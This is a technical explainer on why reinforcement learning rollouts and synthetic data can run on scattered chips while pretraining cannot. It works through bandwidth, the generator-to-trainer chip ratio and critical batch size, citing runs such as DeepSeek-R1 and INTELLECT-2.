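# Reinforcement learning rollouts and synthetic data as ways to use many separate AI chips

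## How rollouts and synthetic data are produced, and why one pretraining run has a ceiling

Rollouts and synthetic data are text that a language model produces and developers then use to train that model or another. A rollout is one attempt by a model at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or action. Reinforcement learning grades many attempts and adjusts the model so that the better ones become more likely. Synthetic data is training text that a model has written, rewritten or filtered. Chips can produce both in separate jobs that barely communicate, which is not true of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning used more chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use) than pretraining in some recent models, and that rollouts account for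 much of reinforcement learning's share.

### How pretraining works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is after any stretch of text. During pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens, and at each one the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. The size of the error is called the loss. The program uses the loss to compute a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The program then makes an update, which is a slight change to all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

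A gradient from a few sentences mostly reflects the peculiarities of those sentences, so the program averages over a batch, often several million tokens, before each update. Batches also allow many chips to work on one model. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so all copies stay identical. The next batch can begin only after this is done. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that every copy must receive about two numbers per weight for each update. For a model with 100 billion weights, that is about 200 billion numbers per update, over months of training.

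Developers also split the model itself, either by dividing single layers across chips or by placing successive layers on different chips. Both methods add communication between chips partway through each batch, so they suit chips that are close together.

A run on 10 trillion tokens with 4 million tokens per batch needs 2.5 million updates, one after another. To finish in three months, the run must complete each update in about three seconds.

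### Why more chips stop helping

The simplest way to employ more chips in the same run is to enlarge the batch. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why this works only up to a point. With a very small batch the gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates that the run needs. With a very large batch the gradient is already almost exact. Two batches drawn at random would give nearly the same one, so doubling the batch doubles the computation and barely improves the update. The critical batch size marks the turn between these conditions: beyond it, more data per update saves few further updates. (The exact formula matters for the theory of the update stage, and less here.)

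In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size for two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took saved versions from different points in pretraining, continued training each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The curve looked much the same for both models, which suggests that a bigger model does not by itself allow a bigger batch. By starting with small batches and doubling their size twice during training, they trained the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and a slightly better loss. This is a useful way to reach the plateau safely, but it does not raise the plateau.

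Merrill and colleagues also found that the gradient noise statistic, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had proposed as a shortcut, underestimated the measured value by several orders of magnitude. The concept has held up better than the shortcut, and older figures based on the latter deserve some caution.

The limit can come earlier when developers run short of text and repeat the same data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best batch size under repetition is smaller than in conventional pretraining. In one example, a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on only 1 billion distinct tokens, reached a lower loss with fewer chips and a smaller batch than with more chips and a larger batch, even when training time was limited.

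Time in transit sets a separate limit. Each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it, and each update needs the weights from the previous update, so these steps must happen in order however many chips are used. A message between two machines in one cluster takes about a microsecond even on a fast network, and even the smallest matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for each such step in a network of a hundred blocks, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds on a cluster of any size. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a single message between chips a thousand kilometres apart takes about 5 milliseconds, longer than that whole update.

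Well before a run reaches this floor, chips begin to sit idle because data does not arrive fast enough. For a three-month run on 2024 hardware, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves, starts to fall markedly above about 10^28 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), a hundred times the largest run at the time. Above about 10^31 FLOP, they estimated, no cluster would finish in time. Both figures come from a simplified network and grow with the square of the batch size. The estimate assumes 4 million tokens per batch. Using the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues measured would raise both figures more than fifteenfold, so the height of the ceiling is much less certain than its existence.

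### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a pretrained model. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. The generator is the set of chips that run the model to produce rollouts. The environment is the software that sets a task, responds to the model's actions and grades the result. The trainer is the set of chips that turn graded rollouts into updates. The policy is the current version of the model being trained.

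Suppose the task is a competition math problem whose answer is 204. The generator writes a group of eight rollouts, which differ because it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each rollout ends with an answer in a prescribed place, and the environment gives one point if that answer is 204 and none otherwise. For a coding task, the environment would instead run the program against a set of tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing space).

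The trainer then turns these points into a direction for the update. A widespread method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict how well the policy ought to do. GRPO drops that model and uses the average of the group as the standard of comparison. For each rollout *i* with reward *r*, the trainer computes an advantage:

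*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. A limit on how far the probability of a token can profitably move in one step keeps the update small, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy. For a group of eight with simple right-or-wrong grading, the formula gives these values:

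| Correct rollouts out of eight | Group average | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none in the group |

A lone success gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure gets a large negative one. When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight fail, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Generating these rollouts still takes the full amount of compute, but comparing them provides nothing that could improve the policy.

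This waste is common. *RePO* (2025) attributes it to tasks that are too easy or too hard, and to policies whose answers have become too alike. In one coding run by Chen and colleagues, an average of 55% of the problems had groups in which every rollout succeeded. One remedy, described in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), is to collect only samples with a non-zero advantage and delay the update until there are enough of them. This lowers the acceptance rate, which is the share of generated rollouts that the trainer uses. At 55% waste, the generator must produce at least 2.2 groups for each one the trainer uses.

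For hard problems, extra rollouts can also provide a training signal that a smaller group would miss. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 92% of the time, compared with 53% for a group of 64. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual group size and mention 64 for the difficult task of writing low-level chip code. Both filtering and larger groups shift work from the trainer to the generator, the part easiest to divide among separate chips.

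After the update, the trainer sends the new weights to the generator, a step called weight synchronisation, and the cycle starts again. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a review of open-source software for reinforcement learning, distinguishes systems that alternate between generation and training on the same chips from those that use separate chips for each job. Weights hardly have to move when the chips are shared, while separate chips require sending them over a network. Separate chips can work at the same time, but the generator may then be using old weights. Policy lag is the number of updates the trainer has made since the weights that produced a rollout. Rollouts also vary greatly in length, and a straggler, one that takes far longer than the others in its batch, can delay everything that depends on the complete group.

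*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for a full-size run. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, each using 512 rollouts (16 for each of 32 questions). That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or up to 65,536 late in the run. Simple rules graded the answers and their format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The generator produced 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for sixteen updates, so the last update in each batch used rollouts from a policy fifteen updates old.

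### Synthetic data as a second job of the same shape

Producing synthetic data starts the same way. A model receives prompts and writes many candidate texts, and a filter keeps the good ones. The difference is that the texts are stored and used in a later training run. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was trained partly on such data. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version of the model generated candidates, and DeepSeek kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects, and used the resulting set of about 800,000 samples for a round of ordinary training on fixed text. DeepSeek also made several smaller models by distillation, which means training one model to match another's outputs or probabilities.

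Because the text can be stored, this job does not need weight synchronisation while it runs. Chips can produce the text whenever they are free, and a slow connection only delays delivery. Stored text has a drawback, however, when it is used to improve the same model that produced it. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on filtered correct answers from the initial model with training on filtered correct answers from the current policy. The two methods did about equally well early on, when the policy was still similar to the initial model. Later, training on the current policy's answers gave clearly better results on both benchmarks. The experiment used a model with only 1.3 billion weights, but it indicates that the looser schedule stored text allows can lead to worse results as training continues.

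### Earlier systems that separated acting from learning

Generation and training were separated before there were language models that reason. In 2016, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues) introduced A3C, which ran many copies of a game-playing program in parallel on one machine, with each copy both playing and computing gradients. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, separated the two jobs on a large scale. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer generation to train the network. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) turned this separation into a general design. Its actors sent records of play, instead of gradients, to a central learner, which corrected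 for the resulting policy lag. One configuration with 500 ordinary processors and a single GPU handled 250,000 game frames per second. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 used the same division over ten months, but its update stage was large. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes up to 1,536 GPUs that averaged their gradients at every step and published new weights every 32 steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 brought large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to an openly available language model.

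### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that developers can make a model more capable without a bigger pretraining run by pooling scattered or idle chips. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) comes close to this. Patel and AJ argue that reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power but not all in one place, and that one data centre could generate and check synthetic data for training in another. Companies size the clusters that serve users for peak demand, so some of those chips are underused at other hours. Patel and AJ report that at least one laboratory already uses such chips to make synthetic data, but they do not name it or say how much its models gained. They still expect pretraining to require the largest sites.

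The weak form of the claim is that generating rollouts is easy to divide among separate chips, while updating the model is not. An engineer at the cloud company Modal says in a talk on AI Engineer's site that training is a single, tightly coupled job that needs one fast network, while rollouts are a fleet of separate serving jobs. The engineer adds that the fleet can grow during a run, while the trainer may not be able to.

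The weak form follows almost directly from how the two computations work, but the strong form holds only under further conditions. A trainer that takes 512 rollouts per update gains nothing from a generator that can supply 50,000 unless it uses the surplus for larger batches, larger groups or stricter selection. The additional rollouts must also contain something the policy can still learn from, which depends on the tasks, the grading and what the model is capable of after pretraining.

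## Calculating how much data must move and how many chips generation can use

How much separate chips can help depends on how much data must move between them and how many of them the work can keep busy. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both. The illustrative run here uses round numbers that don't come from any particular system. The model has 32 billion weights and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. For each update, the trainer uses 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or about 41 million tokens in total.

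*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a real run with numbers close to these. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model on rollouts from outside contributors' chips around the world. The generator produced 4,096 rollouts for each new version of the weights it received, though the trainer split them into eight updates of 512.

### What travels between the sites

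Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a full copy of the example model takes up 64 GB. The trainer must send that copy to every generating site after each update, and the sites send rollouts back. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system in which the generator returns each token with the probability that the generating policy gave it, which the trainer needs to correct for policy lag. At four bytes for each token and four for each probability, 41 million tokens take up 0.33 GB.

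Each extra site needs its own 64 GB of weights, but the 0.33 GB sent back to the trainer is the total for all sites, because each sends only the rollouts it has made. Even if the trainer used only 40% of the rollouts it received, the sites would send only 0.8 GB. Jaghouar and colleagues found the generator's probabilities numerically unstable and had the trainer compute its own, which would halve the return traffic but give the trainer more to compute.

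Pretraining the same model at two sites would need transfers of similar size, but far more often, because the sites would have to swap gradients at every update, with one number per weight. Each site would send 64 GB per update at two bytes per number, or 128 GB at four bytes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) give the 128 GB figure in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*.

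| Transfer | Amount | Interval in the example | Average speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to each generating site | 64 GB | 20 minutes | 0.43 gigabits per second |
| Rollouts from all sites together | 0.33 GB | 20 minutes | 0.002 gigabits per second |
| Pretraining gradients, each way | 64 GB | 3 seconds | 170 gigabits per second |

The 20 minutes is an assumption, close to the 21 or 22 minutes the INTELLECT-2 trainer took to process each set of 4,096 rollouts. Dedicated fibre between a few large data centres can carry 170 gigabits per second, but an ordinary internet connection cannot.

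Most of the 400-fold difference comes from the longer interval between updates. If the reinforcement learning run updated and sent out its weights every three seconds, it would need as much bandwidth as pretraining. It would still tolerate late deliveries better, because a site can keep generating with the weights it has, though with some policy lag, while a pretraining site must wait for the combined gradient.

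How much this tolerance is worth follows from a short calculation. If chips work for a time *T* and then wait for a time *t* while new weights arrive, they are busy for *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*) of the time. For a model with 7 billion weights and 50 seconds of work between deliveries, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that 90% utilisation requires about 20 gigabits per second. The same rule gives 3.8 gigabits per second for the 32-billion-weight example, about nine times what it needs if generation continues during the transfer. (Their method of sending only the weights that have visibly changed cuts the traffic more than a hundredfold.)

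### Why generating sites need not communicate with each other

A rollout depends on the weights, the prompt, the random draws and the environment's responses, but not on any other rollout. Comparing the rollouts in a group requires only one reward from each, so eight sites could each generate one rollout of a group of eight, and the trainer could average the rewards. The trainer combines the rollouts only when it computes the gradient, after the sites have finished generating them.

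The number of chips that generation can use at once is limited, because an update uses a finite number of rollouts and each rollout has to be written in order. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call generation "infinitely parallelizable". *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that every token requires a full pass through the network, which cannot begin until the previous token exists. More chips can produce more rollouts at once, but they cannot write different parts of the same rollout at the same time.

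### How many operations each side performs

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with *N* weights therefore needs about 2*N* operations to generate a token. Training on a token starts with the same forward pass and then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because the program must compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token.

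In the example, generating a token therefore takes 64 billion operations, and training on it takes 192 billion. For a whole update, generation takes 2.6 × 10^18 operations and training takes 7.9 × 10^18. If the trainer uses every rollout, it performs three times as many operations as the generator.

The count leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. Under the formulas in *CWM* and in Besta and colleagues' analysis, attention adds about 10% at 10,000 tokens for a network with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token in each layer, a plausible shape for a model of this size. The share is about the same in generation and training, so the ratio of three hardly changes.

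A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. For such models, *N* counts only the active weights, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does, but the trainer still has to send all the weights. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model that Chen and colleagues used in several of their runs, has 235 billion weights, with 22 billion active for each token. Compared with the dense example, it needs about a third less arithmetic per token but seven times as much weight traffic. Models of this type are therefore harder to serve over slow links than one would expect from their arithmetic alone.

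### Why generation takes more chip-hours

Training takes more operations than generation, but generation usually takes more chip-hours because a chip that generates text spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. Most of the chips should therefore usually be generating text.

To produce one token of one rollout, the chip must read every weight but performs only two operations with each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works this out for Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second. The chip needs 156 operations per byte to be fully used, and a single rollout provides one, so utilisation is about 0.6%. Reading the example model's 64 GB of weights takes 32 milliseconds, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes at least 320 seconds.

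Generating many rollouts at once raises utilisation, because the chip reads the weights once to produce a token for each rollout. *EfficientRollout* (2026) expresses the time for such a step as either the bytes to be read divided by the memory bandwidth or the operations divided by the arithmetic speed, whichever is larger. As long as reading takes longer, additional rollouts add almost no time. Eight at once bring the A100 to about 5% utilisation, and in principle 156 would bring it to 100%. Training avoids this problem because the rollouts are already complete, so the trainer can process thousands of their tokens in parallel.

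Memory usually runs out before the generator reaches that point. For each rollout, the chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. With the network shape assumed above, Besta and colleagues' formula gives 13 GB for one rollout of 10,000 tokens, though many current models use designs that need several times less. The cache must fit in the same memory as the weights. The chip must also read each rollout's cache separately, so the amount of cache data read per rollout does not shrink when more rollouts share a chip.

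In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured how throughput changed with the number of simultaneous rollouts for a 7-billion-weight model on Nvidia's H100. Throughput rose almost in proportion up to 128 rollouts and kept rising up to 256. The chip's specifications suggest an optimum of several thousand. Stragglers lower utilisation further, because a chip that started with 256 rollouts may end up working on a few long ones.

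Newer hardware worsens the imbalance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists the same memory bandwidth, 576 trillion bytes per second, for two successive generations of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, while arithmetic speed rises from 720 to 1,080 quadrillion operations per second. With weights stored in four bits, each copy of a model would need about 310 simultaneous rollouts to keep the older rack's arithmetic units busy, and about 470 on the newer one.

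Measured times agree with this. Rollouts take nearly 70% of each training step in *EfficientRollout* and 70 to 80% of training time in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). If the same chips alternate between generation and training, generation uses two to four times as many chip-hours as everything else, although it may involve fewer operations.

### The ratio of generator chips to trainer chips

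The number of chips each side needs follows from its operations and its utilisation. Let *D* be the number of tokens that the trainer uses and *P* the peak speed of a chip. Let u_g and u_t be the utilisation of the generator and the trainer, and *a* the acceptance rate. To supply *D* usable tokens, the generator must produce *D* ÷ *a*. This gives:

Generator chip time = 2*N* × *D* ÷ (*a* × u_g × *P*)

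Trainer chip time = 6*N* × *D* ÷ (u_t × *P*)

When both sides run at once, the slower one sets the pace, as Wu and colleagues' own formula for the step time in *LlamaRL* also states. The best division of chips therefore lets both finish together. Dividing the first line by the second gives the number of generator chips for each trainer chip:

**generator ÷ trainer = u_t ÷ (3 × *a* × u_g)**

Suppose that the trainer reaches 30% utilisation and the generator 5%, and that the trainer uses 40% of the generated tokens. The ratio is then 0.30 ÷ (3 × 0.4 × 0.05), or 5 to 1. These inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them:

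| Trainer utilisation | Generator utilisation | Acceptance rate | Generator chips per trainer chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.4 | 5 |
| 21% | 5% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.1 | 20 |

The fourth row's 21% is the pretraining utilisation in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so 30% may be too high for some trainers. An acceptance rate of 0.4 matches a coding run in which Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of rollouts. However, the formula uses the share of tokens, which can differ a good deal from the share of rollouts. Many of the discarded rollouts were unfinished, and a rollout that stops early takes less compute than a complete one.

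A high ratio is not good in itself, because it rises when the generator wastes more of its capacity or the trainer rejects more of the output, and neither makes the model better. Some rejection is useful, though. Jaghouar and colleagues filtered out rollouts with zero advantage and noted that the extra generation let them use more contributors.

They also report that generation used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training. By the simple count, an acceptance rate of 0.4 gives a ratio of only 0.8, and a ratio of 4.5 would mean the trainer used only 7% of the generated tokens. Their figure may therefore include much discarded work, or it may measure how many FLOP the contributors' chips could have performed rather than how many they did.

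### How many chips the example can occupy

With the 5 to 1 assumptions and A100 chips, each update takes about 23 chip-hours of training and 117 of generation. Finishing an update every 20 minutes would require 70 chips for training and 350 for generation. The generation chips would have to produce 10,240 rollouts in that time to yield 4,096 usable for training.

A trainer ten times as large could finish an update every two minutes and would need 3,500 generator chips to supply it. Each rollout would still take at least 320 seconds, so the trainer would make two or three updates before a new rollout finished. Piché and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in their system, where more chips produce proportionally more rollouts but doubling the chips also doubles the policy lag.

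Developers could avoid the lag by making the trainer wait until every rollout from the latest weights is complete, but then most of the additional chips would save no time. Reading the weights limits generation speed, so 10,240 chips with one rollout each would need the same 320 seconds as 1,280 chips with eight rollouts each. The number of chips that generation can use therefore depends on how quickly the trainer can make useful updates, how many rollouts each update can include and how much lag the training method tolerates.

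### Costs that the formula leaves out

Long inputs shift the ratio towards the trainer. For example, a model that answers questions about a large codebase reads many more tokens than it writes. The generator can process input tokens in parallel, and *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) finds that this runs near the chip's peak speed, while writing tokens leaves most arithmetic units idle. The trainer, however, may have to run forward and backward passes over the whole text. If the example had nine input tokens for every generated one, and the generator read them at 50% utilisation, the ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.

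Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed such a shift in *AREAL-DTA*. Their model used tools in conversations with many turns, and the rollouts repeated so much earlier text that only about one token in nine was new. With eight GPUs, training was fastest when two generated and six trained. After they changed the trainer to process shared text only once, it was fastest when five generated and three trained. The right number of generator chips depends on the trainer's software as well as on the task.

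Long waits for environments lower the generator's utilisation and raise the number of generator chips required. While a sandbox starts up or runs a test, the unfinished rollout usually stays in the generator's memory. The chip can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but only if it has enough memory left for them.

Judge models, which grade answers that simple rules cannot check, also add to the work outside the trainer. A judge that reads a finished rollout and returns a score needs only one forward pass, which takes fairly little compute. A judge that writes out its reasoning is a second generator, with the same poor utilisation, and one that grades every step needs even more compute. Besta and colleagues point out that judges with fixed weights can run as independent services, so this work is as easy to place elsewhere as the rollouts.

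To save memory, trainers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds 2*N* operations per token. Computing the policy's probabilities separately adds another 2*N*. Jaghouar and colleagues did both, which raises the total from 6*N* to 10*N* and would lower the example's ratio from 5 to 3. However, the utilisation figure may already account for some of this extra work. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, does not count recomputation as useful work, so recomputation already lowers the utilisation it reports.

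### What does not split

Each generating site must be able to run the whole model. According to *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), serving one copy of a large model takes hundreds of gigabytes of memory, more than a single common chip holds. Wu and colleagues spread each generator copy of Meta's model with 405 billion weights over 8 to 32 GPUs. Chen and colleagues used 64 GPUs per copy in one run. The chips that share a copy have to exchange results for every token they produce.

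The link speed the chips need depends on how developers divide the model among them. If they divide each layer, the chips typically have to combine partial results twice per layer, or 128 times per token in a network with 64 layers. If the chips were 1,000 kilometres apart, each message would take about 5 milliseconds, and these exchanges would add almost two hours to a rollout of 10,000 tokens. The delay is noticeable even within a data centre. In *LlamaRL*, a step with the 405-billion-weight model took 241 seconds with 32 GPUs per generator copy and 60 seconds with 8, although the faster configuration also used smaller number formats and a different trainer layout.

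Placing successive layers on different chips requires far fewer exchanges. If two sites 1,000 kilometres apart each held half of the layers, every token would require one round trip between them, adding about 100 seconds to the same rollout. The chips can work on other rollouts while they wait, but those rollouts need memory too. *Glinthawk* (2025) shows how this lowers throughput, because a longer delay between chips requires more batches to be in progress at once, and each batch must then be smaller to fit in memory. A scattered pool of chips can therefore produce rollouts from a large model efficiently only if each site has enough closely linked chips to hold a complete copy of the model, with memory left over for many rollouts at a time.

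## What the update stage still limits, in theory

However many sites generate rollouts, the trainer has to make its updates one after another, as in pretraining. If a hundred sites computed gradients from the same weights and the trainer averaged them, the result would be a single update based on a hundred times as much data. More rollouts can therefore help only by making each update better or by letting the next one start sooner.

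### How batch size determines the number of updates

McCandlish and colleagues derived the limit on useful batch size from the noise in the gradient. Let *G* be the true gradient, which the trainer would get from unlimited data. A batch of *B* independent examples gives an estimate that is right on average but varies from batch to batch, and the variance shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ *B*. The gradient noise scale compares the variance for a single example, summed over all weights, with the squared length of the true gradient:

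B_noise ≈ (total variance of single-example gradients) ÷ |*G*|²

When the batch is this large, noise and signal in the estimate are equally strong. (The exact version also takes the curvature of the loss into account. In their measurements the two versions usually differed by a small constant factor.)

A noisy gradient forces the trainer to take smaller steps. McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss around the current weights with a quadratic function and found the best improvement one can expect from a single update:

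improvement = (largest possible improvement) ÷ (1 + B_noise ÷ *B*)

Averaged over a whole run, this leads to two formulas for the cost of reaching a given level of performance:

**S = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)**

**E = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)**

Here *S* is the number of updates and *E* is the number of examples. S_min is the number of updates needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min ÷ S_min, and the theory predicts that it is close to the average noise scale during the run.

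| Batch size | Updates needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ × B_crit | 5 × S_min | 1.25 × E_min |
| B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 × S_min | 5 × E_min |
| 16 × B_crit | 1.06 × S_min | 17 × E_min |

Suppose a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that every update takes the same time. Quadrupling the batch from B_crit then requires four times as many chips and shortens the run by 37.5%. Quadrupling the batch again cuts the length of that shorter run by only 15%. Even with unlimited rollouts, training would need at least half as many updates as at B_crit.

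The derivation assumes a well-chosen learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the weights) and considers only the next step, not the whole run. In reinforcement learning, the data also change as the policy changes. McCandlish and colleagues therefore tested the formulas on complete training runs for seven Atari games. The results mostly followed the predicted curve, with some scatter. They could not run a full comparison of batch sizes for the five-player version of Dota 2, but they measured a noise scale of at least 10 million observations. In its summary of the work, OpenAI said the best batch size for five-player Dota was more than 10,000 times that for the simple game Pong.

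McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to be larger for tasks with rare rewards and long time horizons, which fairly describes much reinforcement learning on language models today. Their numbers cannot be applied directly to language models, because they count observations, which are single moments in a game that contains thousands of them, while language-model batches are usually counted in complete rollouts. The shortcut of estimating B_crit from gradient noise also failed badly when Merrill and colleagues tested it in pretraining, so training runs at several batch sizes are better evidence.

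### Measurements with language models

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, used GRPO to train a model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token, on competition mathematics. They kept eight rollouts per problem and varied the number of problems per update, which took the batch from 512 to 32,768 rollouts. Each time they doubled the batch, they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of two.

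Runs with 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts per update all needed about 123,000 rollouts to reach 77% on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025, and the run with 512 needed slightly fewer. Increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 therefore cut the number of updates from 120 to 15 with almost no extra data. The runs with 16,384 and 32,768 rollouts per update needed 1.6 times as much data. On the same hardware, the run with 8,192 finished first, after 8.4 hours, while the run with 16,384 took 14.7 hours.

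Applied to these results, the formula for *E* suggests a B_crit of about 25,000 rollouts based on the run with 16,384, and about 52,000 based on the run with 32,768. The size of the gradients suggests a value in the same range. Doubling the batch would shrink a gradient of pure noise to 0.71 times its length, but the last doubling shrank the gradient only to 0.82 times its length, which corresponds to a noise scale of about 30,000.

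These estimates are rough. Li and colleagues tested accuracy only at intervals, and the run with 16,384 rollouts per update had already reached 79.6% at the checkpoint they counted, so it may have passed 77% with less data. They also tuned only the learning rate, and better tuning of other settings might have extended the efficient range. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more rollouts. A developer who adds generators and leaves the other settings alone could easily mistake poor tuning for a critical batch size.

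In a separate experiment that used PPO, a different model and different problems, the efficient range ended sooner. Learning curves matched from 256 to 2,048 rollouts per update and diverged at 4,096. PPO also trains a critic, a model that predicts how well the policy will do. The critic's gradients stayed noisy as the batch grew, so the useful batch size may differ between the policy and the critic.

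Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for the best combination of problems per update, rollouts per problem and number of updates within a fixed budget of total rollouts. Their experiments took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 moderately easy mathematics problems per update, a model with 7 billion weights benefited from up to 512 rollouts per problem, or 16,384 per update, but gained nothing more from 2,048 per problem, or 65,536 per update. When the researchers cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of rollouts per problem fell to 256 because the model began to overfit.

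Cheng and colleagues attribute the value of large groups partly to how they handle interference, where an update that improves the policy on one problem makes it worse on another. More rollouts per problem spread the gains more evenly. But when the total number of rollouts is fixed, larger groups mean fewer problems. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), eight rollouts per problem gave a noisier gradient than one rollout on each of eight times as many problems, and the gap grew when the tasks came from several fields. Li and colleagues saw no clear difference between groups of 8 and 16 with the same total number of rollouts, so the effect may be small once groups are already in use.

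Longer tasks should raise the useful batch size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that a policy gradient multiplies the reward for a whole rollout by a sum with one term for each action. Each additional action adds random variation, but the reward remains a single number. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the true gradient does not shrink as tasks lengthen, the noise scale can grow at most in proportion to the number of actions. When the researchers lengthened two simulated control tasks 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose 41-fold in one (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold in the other (from 144 to 4,032).

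Their language-model runs are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of length. GRPO reached its best average test score on short mathematics problems with 1,024 rollouts per update. On command-line tasks lasting dozens of turns, it needed 2,048, the largest batch tested, to match PPO. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the second had only one training run per setting.

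| Experiment | Rollouts per update |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GRPO on mathematics | Efficient up to 8,192; 1.6 times the data at 16,384 |
| Li and colleagues, PPO on mathematics, science and logic | Efficient up to 2,048; curves diverge at 4,096 |
| Cheng and colleagues, easier mathematics | Gains up to 16,384; none from 65,536 |
| Wei and colleagues, GRPO on short mathematics | Best average score at 1,024 |
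| Wei and colleagues, GRPO on command-line tasks | Level with PPO at 2,048, the largest tested |

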